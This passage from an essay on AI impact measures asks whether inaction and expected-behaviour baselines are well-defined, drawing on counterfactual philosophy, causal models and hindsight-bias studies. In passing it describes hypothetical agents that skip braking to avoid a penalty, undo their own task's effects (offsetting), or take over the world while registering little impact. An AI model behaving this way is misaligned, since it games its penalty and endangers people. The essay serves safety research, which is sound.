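| This morning, in the garage | 30 minutes | 45 minutes lost |
| Ten years ago | 40 minutes | 35 minutes lost |

The first row is the stepwise inaction baseline, so the stepwise and initial versions differ only in how far back the inaction begins. "The garage" seems like a natural starting point because we think of a drive as a single event with a beginning. Nothing about the driver makes this morning a better starting point than last night, when he decided to stay up late.

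Krakovna, posting as Vika, offers a partial solution for artificial agents. If an agent receives a reward only when it completes a task, its designer can restart the inaction baseline at each reward. By analogy, the driver's last completed task might be getting home the evening before, which would put his car in the garage. But this works only for an agent whose designer has specified its tasks, and the commuter doesn't know when the strangers around her last finished something.

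Shah applied this objection only to explanations of what impact means to humans, and said the inaction baseline seemed fine in reinforcement learning. He expected researchers to stop relying on episodes eventually. Impact measures would then have to work without episodes too, and he thought it plausible that they could.

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested that the designer could train a "dumber" policy and use it in place of the no-op at each step, to capture what should happen normally. For a car, this policy might stay in lane and stop at red lights, so the baseline would need neither a comatose driver nor an empty road. An ordinary drive would then have almost no impact and falling asleep would have a large one, as under Shah's baseline, and nobody would have to ask the commuter what she expected. Turner gave the idea only a couple of sentences, though, and did not say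 how a designer should decide which behaviour is normal.

### What they agreed on and what they left open

Krakovna's main reply to Shah was that his baseline is a counterfactual too. To say that the sleeping driver delayed the commuter by 45 minutes, we have to work out how her trip would have gone if the driver had stayed awake as she expected. That scenario is as hypothetical as the one in which he stayed in the garage. Shah agreed at once and said he had meant to suggest that baselines are counterfactuals and counterfactuals are hard, so perhaps no natural baseline exists.

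This was a significant concession. He had proposed the expected-behaviour baseline as the natural choice "to the extent that there is" one, and he now conceded that there might be none. The same doubt applies to Krakovna's position, because she had called inaction natural and then had to choose whether it meant a driver who is unconscious or one who is at home.

Krakovna added that Shah's baseline needs a lot of information from the person, which is subjective and may be hard to obtain, and that people may not even agree with themselves about what they expected. But she also wrote that, since Shah didn't intend his baseline for penalties, it might not have to be well-defined or get by with little human input, and that it was a good source of intuition about what feels impactful to people. Shah replied that this was his main point. He accepted that there is no clear way to implement his baseline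 in code, and that it depends on fuzzy concepts that don't always apply, even when humans interpret them.

He had already limited his claim in an edit to the driving comment, where he wrote that expected behaviour was the natural baseline for predicting what humans would say is impactful. He had no strong opinion on the natural baseline for preventing a catastrophe by penalising impact, though he thought the driving example counted against stepwise inaction there too. Krakovna's red-light example supports him on this, since an AI that is penalised for every departure from a collision course has a reason not to brake.

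Krakovna left the question of penalties open in the thread. She said that inaction baselines can encourage offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own work to bring the world back to the baseline, and she was not sure that any baseline could meet every sensible criterion. She is more hopeful in her post as Vika, where she argues that a modified initial inaction baseline can meet all the criteria she lists if the designer has specified the task reward well. None of those criteria is about what feels impactful to people. Krakovna later wrote that impact measures are not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, and that she had moved on to other work.

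Somebody could test Shah's narrower claim, about what people would say, by asking them. In the thread he supported it with the driving example and his own sense of the right answer, and he later gave less weight to intuitions from Turner's series. Krakovna did not dispute his answer for normal driving. Neither discussed a case like the double-parked van, where a person expects the harm and still resents it.

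## Is "what would have happened" well-defined?

Shah and Krakovna agreed that counterfactuals are hard, but neither said why. There are at least five difficulties, and each needs its own remedy.

| Difficulty | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No fact settles the answer | A coin obeys pure chance and nobody ever tosses it. Would it have landed heads? | Asking for a probability instead |
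| A fact settles it, but nobody can observe that fact | A poker player folds, and the dealer shuffles the deck before anyone sees the next card. Would it have completed her flush? | A record of the hidden fact |
| The question leaves too much open | If Caesar had commanded in Korea, which weapons would he have used? | A more specific question |
| The answer costs too much to compute | Two chess programs with no randomness play a game. Who would have won if White had opened differently? | More computing time |
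| The agent is asking about its own algorithm | An agent knows that it will take a $10 note. What would it get if it took a $5 note instead? | A theory of such reasoning, which nobody has yet |

When a hidden fact or a long computation makes a baseline impossible to use in practice, the question of what would have happened still has one right answer. There may be no right answer if no fact settles the question or if the question is too vague.

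### Caesar in Korea

Suppose a match is lying unused in a dry room. If someone had struck it, it would have lit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, the philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 that this depends on other facts staying the same, such as there being oxygen in the room. But we can't keep every fact the same, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that would still hold if someone had struck the match, but to identify those we already need to know what would have happened.

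The same problem arises with the delivery robot. To work out whether the vase would have survived if the robot had stayed still, we keep the fact that the window was shut and discard the fact that the vase broke.

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis answered Goodman with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On their accounts, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds with A that are most similar to ours. In Lewis's version, some world with both A and C must be more similar to ours than any world with A but not C.

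This only helps if we know what counts as similar. W. V. Quine imagined Caesar commanding in the Korean War. We can say that he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. The first sounds right if we are discussing his ruthlessness, and the second if we are discussing the weapons he knew. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, held that it is right to say either, though not both together, because the context settles which similarities matter. Quine thought such pairs cast doubt on the whole idea of a systematic analysis, according to the *Notes to Counterfactuals* that accompany the encyclopedia entry.

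Lewis did say which similarities usually matter, in reply to an objection from Kit Fine. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails is much more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war, so the similarity account seems to imply that there would have been no war.

Lewis replied that everyday resemblance counts for little or nothing. The closest world is the one that first avoids large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, then matches as much of our history as possible exactly, and then avoids small violations. A few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain is one small violation, and history matches ours exactly until then. Stopping the signal takes a second violation, and the match afterwards is still imperfect, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and a tape has recorded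 the click. Removing every such trace would take a large, widespread violation, so the closest world is the one with the war.

This gives a fairly definite recipe for an inaction baseline, in which history stays as it was until just before the robot acts, a small change stops it, and events then follow the laws of nature. It also rules out what Lewis called back-tracking. Suppose the robot would only stay in the hall if nobody had asked it to deliver the parcel. One could then argue that, if it had stayed, nobody would have asked it, so the resident would have had to deliver the parcel herself, and she would have opened the door. Lewis allowed that some conversations call for this reasoning, but he didn't think it was our usual way of understanding counterfactuals.

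He deliberately left the recipe somewhat vague. A match a foot away from the striking surface can't strike it instantly, so the imagined history needs a short transition, which may happen in several ways. A robot rolling towards the door also has to stop somehow. If its brakes come on, it may stop in the hall, but if its battery dies, it may roll on and block the doorway.

### A coin that nobody tossed

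Even a very specific question may have no answer if the world is subject to chance. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. One of them is right, although they will never know which. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thought we have no reason to say either of them is right in the second story. Hájek goes further and says both are wrong, because if the toss is really a matter of chance, there is no particular way it would have landed.

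He then argues that the odds make no difference. Take a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of tails, and suppose someone insists that it would land heads if tossed. They should say the same about each toss in a series of 100 million, since no toss is special. Putting those claims together, they have to say that all 100 million tosses would land heads. But we should expect about 100 tails, and the probability of getting none is

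$$0.999999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

Hájek argues that a high chance of heads can't make it true that a coin would land heads if tossed, or in his slogan, "chanciness undermines wouldiness". Quantum mechanics appears to extend the problem to nearly everything. If you drop a plate, there is a minute chance that it will pass through the floor, so on his view "if I dropped this plate, it would break" is false. He grants that such sentences are still reasonable to assert.

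A defender of the similarity account could say that a world where the plate passes through the floor is too bizarre to be among the closest. Hájek replies that this amounts to denying that the plate *might* pass through the floor, and a low chance doesn't justify denying that.

Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, replies that the argument would also rule out most of our knowledge of the future. Suppose you see a plate slip from someone's hand, but can't tell which hand. You know it will smash, so you know that either it didn't fall from the left hand or it will smash. Since it may have fallen from the left hand, you seem to know that if it did, it will smash. But a plate falling from the left hand has a tiny chance of passing through the floor. If such a chance makes "if" sentences about the future false too, you can't know this one. And since knowing that the plate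 will smash would let you know it, you don't know that the plate will smash either.

Hájek could accept the argument about what would have happened and reject the parallel argument about what will happen. Boylan sees no good reason to treat them differently, since the sentences that motivate both sound equally bad. This shows that Hájek's view has consequences that are very hard to accept, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the argument from 100 million tosses.

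A baseline can avoid most of this dispute because it needs only a probability distribution over outcomes. Boylan notes that Hájek accepts "if I dropped this plate, it would almost certainly break". Suppose the robot loses 4 points for a broken vase, and the vase would have had a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking if the robot had done nothing. Taking that chance into account changes the expected penalty by four trillionths of a point.

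Probabilities help less with Hájek's other argument, about imprecision. "If the robot had done nothing" could mean that it stayed in the hall or that it stopped in the doorway. There is no single probability that the vase breaks until someone specifies which is meant.

### Two models of the same draught

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a more mechanical way to answer these questions. He describes a situation with equations, each giving one variable in terms of its causes. Some causes are background conditions that the model doesn't explain. To find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, one takes three steps:

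1. Infer the background conditions from what actually happened.
2. Replace the actual action with the one in question, leaving the other equations alone.
3. Use the equations to predict the outcome under the same background conditions.

Suppose the robot opened the front door and the vase broke. If we know that only a gust through the window could have broken it, we infer that there was such a gust. We then change the robot's action so that the door stays shut, and predict that the gust breaks the vase anyway. This method is like Lewis's recipe, but it uses equations where Lewis used similarity, so someone has to supply the equations. We can't always determine by experiment which equations are right.

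To see why, let $X$ be 1 if the robot opens the door and 0 if it does nothing. Let $Y$ be 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it survives. The wind depends on a hidden fair coin $U$, which is 0 or 1. In the first model,

$$Y = U$$

so the wind breaks the vase half the time and the door is irrelevant. In the second,

$$Y = X \text{ xor } U$$

which means that the vase breaks when $X$ and $U$ are different. We can imagine that when $U$ is 0 the gust comes from the street, and breaks the vase only if the door is open. When $U$ is 1 it comes down the chimney, and breaks the vase unless it can escape through the open door.

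| Hidden coin | First model, door shut | First model, door open | Second model, door shut | Second model, door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U = 0$ | Survives | Survives | Survives | Breaks |
| $U = 1$ | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Survives |

Suppose we run an experiment in 1,000 houses. In 500 we make the robot open the door, and in the other 500 we make it do nothing. Both models predict about 250 broken vases in each group. A larger experiment wouldn't distinguish the models either, because in both of them the vase has a 50% chance of breaking whether or not the robot opens the door.

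But they differ on what would have happened in a particular house. Suppose the robot opened the door and the vase broke. In the first model, $U$ must have been 1, so the vase would have broken even if the robot had done nothing. In the second, $U$ must have been 0, so the vase would have survived. If a broken vase counts as a loss of 4 points, the robot's impact is 0 in the first model and 4 in the second.

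If we compare only probabilities, the robot has no impact on the vase in either model. But under the second model, comparing outcomes house by house shows that the robot changes what happens to the vase in every house, saving half the vases and breaking the other half. The owner of a broken vase would presumably want to know which model is true of her house.

She might find out from a weather vane. If $U$ is the direction of the wind, there was an answer all along and the experiment didn't record it. But if $U$ is pure chance, it is less clear that the same wind would have blown if the robot had acted differently. People often assume that it would. Lewis mentions a case from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. In its usual form, a gambler declines to bet on heads, and a coin that obeys pure chance lands heads. Most people will say that he would have won if he had bet. They keep the result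 of the toss the same because his bet could not have affected it. Lewis admits that cases of this sort come out differently from one another and that he would like to know why.

### Doing nothing in a complete model

In a small simulated world with no chance events, an inaction baseline has none of these problems. The designer supplies a starting state $s_0$, a no-op $\varnothing$, and a rule $f$ that gives the next state for each state and action. The initial inaction baseline is then

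$$s'_0 = s_0, \qquad s'_{t+1} = f(s'_t, \varnothing)$$

There is exactly one such sequence. Krakovna's team used a world of this kind, in which a conveyor belt carries a piece of sushi towards a person. Suppose the sushi takes four steps to reach the end of the belt, where the person eats it. Everyone who applies the rule will agree that the sushi is gone after five no-ops.

If the rule includes chance, it gives probabilities for the next state instead. The baseline is then a single probability distribution, which still counts as well-defined. But Krakovna gave AXRP an example in which a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the person would have come that day, the sushi would have gone without the agent's help. Otherwise, it would still be there. She wanted to compare the agent with what would have happened on that particular day, which an average over the two cases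 doesn't provide.

She suggested keeping the random seed, the number from which a simulation generates all its chance events. The programmer can then rerun the simulation with the same seed and a robot that does nothing. Krakovna wasn't satisfied, since it is unclear what would serve as the seed in the real world.

The vase example poses a problem even in simulation. One programmer could write the wind as $Y = U$ and another as $Y = X \text{ xor } U$. Their simulations would have identical probabilities, yet rerunning them with the same seed and a different action would give different answers. The same seed may also produce different events if the robot's movements change how many random numbers the program uses. So a model has to specify more than probabilities to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion.

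### A night on the ward

Outside a simulation, nobody has specified what the no-op is. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to control a patient's drip from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The pump is set to 6 ml an hour when the system takes over. At 3 a.m. the patient's blood pressure falls and the system lowers the rate to 4 ml an hour, so the patient receives 40 ml overnight. How much would the patient have received if the system had done nothing? The figures below are invented, but each interpretation is possible.

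| What "doing nothing" means | Amount the patient would have received | What the system changed |
|---|---|---|
| The system sends no instructions after 11 p.m., so the pump keeps running at 6 ml an hour | 48 ml | 8 ml less |
| The pump stops at 11 p.m. and nobody notices | 0 ml | 40 ml more |
| The pump stops at 3 a.m. and nobody notices | 24 ml | 16 ml more |
| The pump stops at 11 p.m., and half an hour later a nurse restarts it at 6 ml an hour | 45 ml | 5 ml less |
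| The hospital never bought the system, and a night nurse runs the pump at 5 ml an hour | 40 ml | Nothing |

We could know every detail of the pump, the patient and the nurses and still not know which row to use, because we would have to decide what "nothing" means. Once a designer decides, the baseline is well-defined, but another designer could choose differently without being wrong about the facts.

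The rows differ in which no-op they use, when the inaction begins, and how people respond to it. The response may be the hardest to specify, because many people in a hospital are responsible for noticing when a machine stops working. If we assume that they also do nothing, we credit the system with preventing a disaster that a nurse would have prevented, but if we let them respond, we have to predict when they would notice and what they would do.

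We also have to decide which chance events to hold fixed. The patient's blood pressure fell at 3 a.m. Would it have fallen if the system had done nothing since 11 p.m.? If the cause was a chance event unrelated to the pump, we can hold that event fixed, as people do with the gambler's coin. But if we look closely enough, it becomes difficult to say which events are unrelated to the pump. Its sound might wake the patient, who calls a nurse, who then reaches the next patient a minute later.

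Lewis gives a similar example, in which Nixon presses the button but the signal fails in the wire. Nixon's memoirs might then be slightly more sanctimonious. They would affect a few hundred of his millions of readers differently, and some of those readers would make different decisions at crucial moments of their lives. Lewis didn't think this world could stay closely similar for long to one where Nixon never pressed the button. If tiny differences grow like this, whether a machine acts affects almost everything that happens later, at least slightly.

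In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked how an impact measure could tell a butterfly whose wings change next year's weather from an AI that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. One answer is to compare probabilities. The butterfly may change which storms occur, but a forecaster would put the chance of a hurricane hitting the city at about the same level either way. The AI makes that chance much higher. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend this comparison, since they ask which changes someone could predict in advance.

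It also means giving up the specific counterfactual that Krakovna wanted for the sushi, because comparing probabilities doesn't show what the agent changed on a particular day. But if we compare particular days instead, almost everything that happens later may count as the agent's doing. A designer could try to keep some chance events and redraw others, but would have to decide which ones to keep.

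Comparing probabilities also requires deciding how much detail to include. A complete description of the world includes whether the AI is running, so any completely described world has zero probability either if the AI came on or if it stayed off. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, is therefore infinite, whether the AI is harmless or dangerous.

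They avoid this by comparing only the varied quantities that their measure tracks. These can't include the AI's electricity consumption, because it reveals whether the AI is on, but they might include the whole county's. They also have to divide continuous quantities, such as air pressure, into ranges. In the hospital example, the system may have had no impact in any of the table's five rows if the only variable is whether the patient is alive at breakfast, but it had an impact in four of them if we count millilitres.

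### The wire through the gas

Armstrong and Levinstein settle some of these choices by putting an unstable gas in the way of the AI's start signal. If the gas blocks the signal, that fixes when the inaction begins and what causes it, so we don't have to imagine a robot stopping halfway across a room. The chance of a blockage can be extremely small, as long as it isn't zero, because it doesn't affect what the world would be like given a blockage.

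It helps that the cause is random. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, and note that someone interested in the AI's causal effects might prefer a counterfactual. The two can differ considerably. Suppose an AI fails to start once in a thousand attempts because of a city-wide power cut, and once in a million because of the gas. If we condition only on its failure to start, the probability of a power cut is

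$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.000001} \approx 99.9\%$$

The baseline would then be a city without electricity, and the AI would seem responsible for the city having power. Conditioning on the gas blocking the signal avoids this problem, because the gas is unrelated to the power supply.

The device doesn't settle how people would react. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the designers would probably try again. If they succeeded ten minutes later, the comparison world would contain the same AI, only ten minutes behind. An AI that took over the world might then have little measurable impact, since it would have taken over in the comparison world too. They suggest that the AI could be built to ignore these later attempts. The baseline would then assume that the designers give up after one failure.

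People might also change their behaviour because they can see that the AI is running. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing it in a box to hide whether it is on, so that any visible difference comes from its decisions. This makes the two worlds easier to compare, but it isn't an option for a delivery robot.

The designer must also choose which probabilities to use. Once the AI is running, it knows that the signal got through, so the probability of a blockage is zero and the calculation would require dividing by zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use a prior distribution, which doesn't yet include this knowledge. Two designers might choose different priors, and they would also have to decide whether to include anything the AI has learned since it started. If it learns of an earthquake that it couldn't have caused, the designer may want to include the earthquake in the baseline.

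Armstrong and Levinstein describe a case in which an AI has to assume that another AI is inactive, even when it can see otherwise. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid, and each has to plan as if the other is switched off. This works if neither can observe the other. If they are robots that can meet, each has to explain away seeing the other active. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

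### When an agent asks about itself

A similar problem can arise for a single agent that knows its own program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function from the buttons he presses to what appears on the screen. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her choice is one more fact about that world. If she knows enough about herself to work out what she will do, it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if she did something else.

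Suppose Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. If she is certain she will take the $10, the probability that she takes the $5 is zero. To calculate what she would get given that she takes the $5, she has to divide zero by zero.

Ordinary logic doesn't settle what would have happened, because it makes "if A then C" true whenever A is false. If a robot can prove that it won't take the no-op, it can prove both that if it does, the vase survives, and that if it does, the vase breaks. Similarity accounts of counterfactuals have the same trouble when the supposition is true in no possible world. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles*, defends the orthodox view that all such counterfactuals are true. If they are, the robot can't use them to choose which outcome is its baseline.

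Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent's own reasoning can even lead it to make the worse choice. Their agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 would give it more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It would therefore take the $5 if it proved this sentence: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

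Suppose the sentence has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is then true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, one can prove the sentence itself. With enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

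Making the agent slightly uncertain about its actions avoids dividing by zero, but its predictions may still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left. It believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It can now predict what would happen if it turned right, but it predicts the effects of the damage rather than those of turning right. A robot could make the same mistake about its no-op. If it believed that it would stand still only after a serious malfunction, the baseline would include the malfunction's other possible effects.

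None of this affects a resident who wonders what would have happened if the robot had stayed in the hall. She is asking about another agent, as Krakovna and Shah were in their examples of the bus and the road. It also doesn't affect a designer who calculates the baseline in a simulation, because the designer is in Alexei's position and can enter any action for the robot. The gas avoids the contradiction too, because it could have blocked the signal whatever the AI's program would do once it was running.

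The problem does arise if the agent calculates its baseline by asking what would happen if its program chose the no-op, and it can predict that the program won't. An agent using the stepwise inaction baseline has to ask that question at every step. Copies of the agent create related difficulties, because if one copy's program had chosen to do nothing, the others might have done nothing too.

They also appear when other people can predict what the agent will do. An agent can learn about actions it wouldn't normally take by occasionally trying them at random. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this reveals only what happens when the action is a surprise. In their example, a man applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell what kind of person he is. He might get away with a single random theft, but if stealing were his policy, the interviewer would see it and not hire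 him.

The same is true of doing nothing. If the delivery robot stops unexpectedly, the parcel stays in the hall, but if the resident had known it would never move, she would have taken the parcel next door herself or not bought the robot. Similarly, the blocked signal in Armstrong and Levinstein's device gives a baseline where the AI unexpectedly fails to start, which may be very different from a world where its designers decided not to build it.

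## Is "what the human expected" well-defined?

Whether Krakovna was right to call Shah's baseline a counterfactual depends on what "expected" refers to. If it refers to a forecast the person made earlier, nobody has to work out what would have happened, because the forecast is a fact about that person's mind, however bad it was. Similarly, we can tell how much more rain fell than a forecaster predicted by comparing the rainfall with the forecast, without asking what the weather would have been otherwise.

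### The forecast and the substitution

Let $o$ be what happened, $v(o)$ its worth to the person, and $F$ the probabilities that the person gave to the possible outcomes beforehand. The impact from all sources is then

$$I = v(o) - \mathbb{E}_F[v]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F[v]$ is the average worth of those outcomes, weighted by $F$. This is the previous-state baseline, and it needs no counterfactual.

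It also says nothing about who did what. To find the impact of one agent $i$, we put the action that the person expected in place of the actual one and leave the rest of the world as it was:

$$I_i = v\big(o(a_i, w)\big) - v\big(o(\hat{a}_i, w)\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is what the agent did, $\hat{a}_i$ is what the person expected it to do, and $w$ is everything else, including what other agents did. The formula is Shah's expected-behaviour baseline. Krakovna is right about this formula, because using it requires working out what $\hat{a}_i$ would have led to. It therefore has the usual problems with counterfactuals, such as deciding which chance events to hold fixed.

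If the passenger on the crowded bus was sure of an uneventful ride, the formulas give the same figures as before. X's impact is −52 − (−50) = −2 for the sore foot, and Y's is −52 − (−2) = −50 for the wallet. These add up to −52.

The individual impacts stop adding up to the total once the passenger is less naive. Say he knew about pickpockets on this route and thought he had a 10% chance of losing his wallet, but suspected nobody in particular. His forecast was then worth −5, so the total impact is −47. But he still expected X and Y to just stand there, so their impacts are still −2 and −50. These sum to −52, which differs from the total by the 5 points of loss he expected but didn't attribute to anyone.

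We could divide his suspicion equally among the 20 other passengers, giving each a 0.5% chance of stealing the wallet. Y's impact is then −49.75. On a day when nobody steals anything, each passenger is credited with 0.25 points, which adds up to the 5 points by which the ride went better than he expected. But these credits don't match how people feel, since hardly anyone is even slightly grateful to each of the other passengers for not stealing.

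The second formula also requires deciding whether $\hat{a}_i$ is an action or a rule for choosing actions. Suppose a commuter expects the driver ahead of her to go straight on at the next junction, but the lights turn red and he stops. If we replace his stop with the action she expected and keep the red light, he drives through it and hits a cyclist, so his stopping counts as saving a life. It seems better to say that she expected him to follow the rule of going on green and stopping on red. He did, so his impact is zero. But she would probably never have thought to state that rule.

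### Expectations that nobody has thought about

Most of what people expect of each other is like this. The commuter sets off for work without considering whether a driver will fall asleep at the wheel. If we asked her at breakfast how likely that is, she might make up a number, and it would be odd to call that number a belief she already held. Her behaviour is some evidence of what she expects, since she leaves no spare time for a crash, but it fits a probability of one in a thousand as well as one in a million.

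This vagueness matters little for rare events. If she would lose 45 minutes to a crash, a one-in-a-thousand chance of one changes her forecast by less than three seconds. It matters more for fairly common events, where the difference between a 30% and a 70% chance may completely change the answer.

The baseline also depends on when the expectation is measured. Suppose a thief announces at noon that he will take your wallet at one o'clock, and he is too strong to resist. Relative to what you expected at 11:30, the theft's impact is the loss of your wallet, but relative to what you expected at 12:30 it has no impact, because you already expected it. You had a definite expectation at both times, so the baseline is well-defined only once someone chooses which time to use.

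### A friend who is often late

Krakovna doubted whether one person's expectations are always consistent. She wrote that when somebody's behaviour surprises her, a voice in her head often tells her that it was predictable from their past behaviour.

Suppose a woman is meeting a friend for lunch at one. He was half an hour late for seven of their last ten lunches and on time for the other three. This morning he promised in a message to be on time. She arrives at one, with a book in her bag, and he arrives at half past.

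Going by his record, she should have expected to wait 0.7 × 30 = 21 minutes, so she waited 9 minutes longer than expected. If she believed the message, she waited 30 minutes longer. Her punctuality suggests that she believed it, but the book suggests that she didn't. One could average the two forecasts, but she has never given them weights, and it isn't obvious that her mind contains any. There may be no fact about which forecast was her expectation. In that case, the answer could be anywhere from 9 to 30 minutes, though she waited longer than expected on any answer in that range.

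It is also possible that her two voices aren't both making predictions. A parent who tells a teenager "I expect better of you" after a third detention may have seen the detention coming. "Expect" here means something like "have a right to". The woman may be sure her friend will be late and still hold him to one o'clock, because he promised. The impact is then zero measured against her forecast and 30 minutes measured against her standard. This problem differs from disagreement between forecasts, because better knowledge of her beliefs won't solve it. Shah said he meant what people would call impactful, and people use both senses of "expect" when they complain.

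We can also choose whether to judge a person against other people or against that person's own habits, as Kahneman and Miller (1986) note in *Norm Theory*. If the friend arrives at ten past one, he is late by most people's standards but early for him.

### What people remember expecting

People who say after an event that it was predictable may not have thought so beforehand. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable something was. Fischhoff (2003) tested for it with students at two Israeli universities in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (a reprint of a 1975 paper).

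In the first experiment, the students read a roughly 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes, including a British victory and a stalemate. One group didn't know how the event had ended. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups had false information.

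Fischhoff ran this six times with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who didn't know the ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version of the Gurkha test, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%.

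This alone doesn't show a mistake, because the ending of a war may be good evidence about how likely it was to end that way. So in the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. In 13 of 16 cases, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the uninformed students had, and the average difference was 9.2 points. In the third, he asked students to guess the answers of others who didn't know the ending, and the difference was 8.7 points.

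A study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth is even closer to the passenger's situation. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

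FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Of Fischhoff's three experiments, the second is the most relevant here because it asks people to recover their own earlier point of view. The two failures are still a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect.

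If we apply the 9.2 points anyway, as an illustration, the passenger who gave his wallet a 10% chance of being stolen would remember giving it 19.2%. The forecast he remembers is worth −9.6 instead of −5, so he would put the impact of losing the wallet at −40.4 when it should be −45. In general, people asked afterwards remember expecting something closer to what happened, which makes the impact look smaller.

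The baseline is still well-defined. If the passenger had a forecast, it doesn't change afterward, and he could have written it down before he got on the bus. Similarly, in the lunch example, the book in the woman's bag is a rough record, which suggests that she doubted her friend before he was late.

### A comparison made after the event

A written record won't help if the person never had the expectation. Kahneman and Miller argue that this is common, because people compare an event with a norm, a set of alternatives that the mind assembles afterward from similar memories and imagined variations. In one of their examples, Marty is fond of his aunt and tends to show his feelings. An observer may be surprised that he doesn't cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. This surprise doesn't require the observer to have predicted that he would cry.

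On this theory, forecasts made in advance are part of the norm, but not all of it. Kahneman and Miller describe two men who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of 138 people, 96% thought the second man would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, so the first formula gives zero for each.

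A defender of the formula could say that the second man receives two pieces of news. "Your flight was delayed" raises his hopes, and "it left five minutes ago" dashes them. The changes cancel, but he may feel each one. This would explain the airport case, but it doesn't fit another study in the same article, in which people recommended compensation for a man shot during a store robbery. They recommended over $100,000 more if he had gone to that store only because his usual one was closed. They judged the chance of getting shot to be equally low in both stores, and nothing in the story raises his hopes first.

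These are judgements about imaginary people, so they are only indirect evidence of how the victims would feel. But the pattern seems fairly solid. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports a successful replication, with 684 participants, of three classic experiments in which people associated more regret with a bad result when it followed from unusual behaviour.

If the comparison is made afterwards, one could pick whichever comparison fits the reaction. Kahneman and Miller partly avoid this by proposing rules about which alternatives come to mind. One rule is that people more readily imagine undoing an exception than a routine. To test this, people were given a story about Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In one version, he had left work early and driven home by his usual route. In the other, he had left at the usual time and taken a scenic route. The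 readers then completed the family's thought, "If only...". Of the answers that mentioned time or route, over 80% changed the unusual one back to normal.

What people say they expected also depends on what we ask. When people saw two players' hands in a card game and had to complete a sentence such as "A would have won if...", most changed A's cards, although changing the other player's would have worked just as well. This affects the second formula because, to fill in $\hat{a}_i$, we have to ask about a particular agent, and asking makes it easier to imagine that agent behaving differently. If we ask the commuter about the sleeping driver, she will say that she expected him to stay awake, but if we ask about the council, she may say just as sincerely that she expected a crash barrier.

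"What the human expected" can mean a forecast that existed beforehand, or a comparison that the event brought to mind. The comparison is also a fact about someone's mind, but nobody could have written it down in advance, and it may depend on who is asking and about whom.

### Comparing an outcome with a gamble

Where there is a forecast, the fact that it is uncertain causes no difficulty in principle. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, show how to compare an outcome with a whole set of possibilities. In their theory, a person's satisfaction has two parts. Consumption utility, $m(c)$, is what the outcome $c$ is worth in itself. Gain–loss utility is how it feels next to a reference point, which is what the person recently believed about the outcome. For a single kind of good and a finite list of possible outcomes $r$, with probabilities $G(r)$, the total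 is

$$U(c \mid G) = m(c) + \sum_r G(r)\, \mu\big(m(c) - m(r)\big)$$

The function $\mu$ turns a difference into a feeling. In the simplest version, $\mu(x)$ is $\eta x$ for gains and $\eta \lambda x$ for losses, where $\eta$ is the weight on these feelings and $\lambda > 1$ makes losses count more than equal gains.

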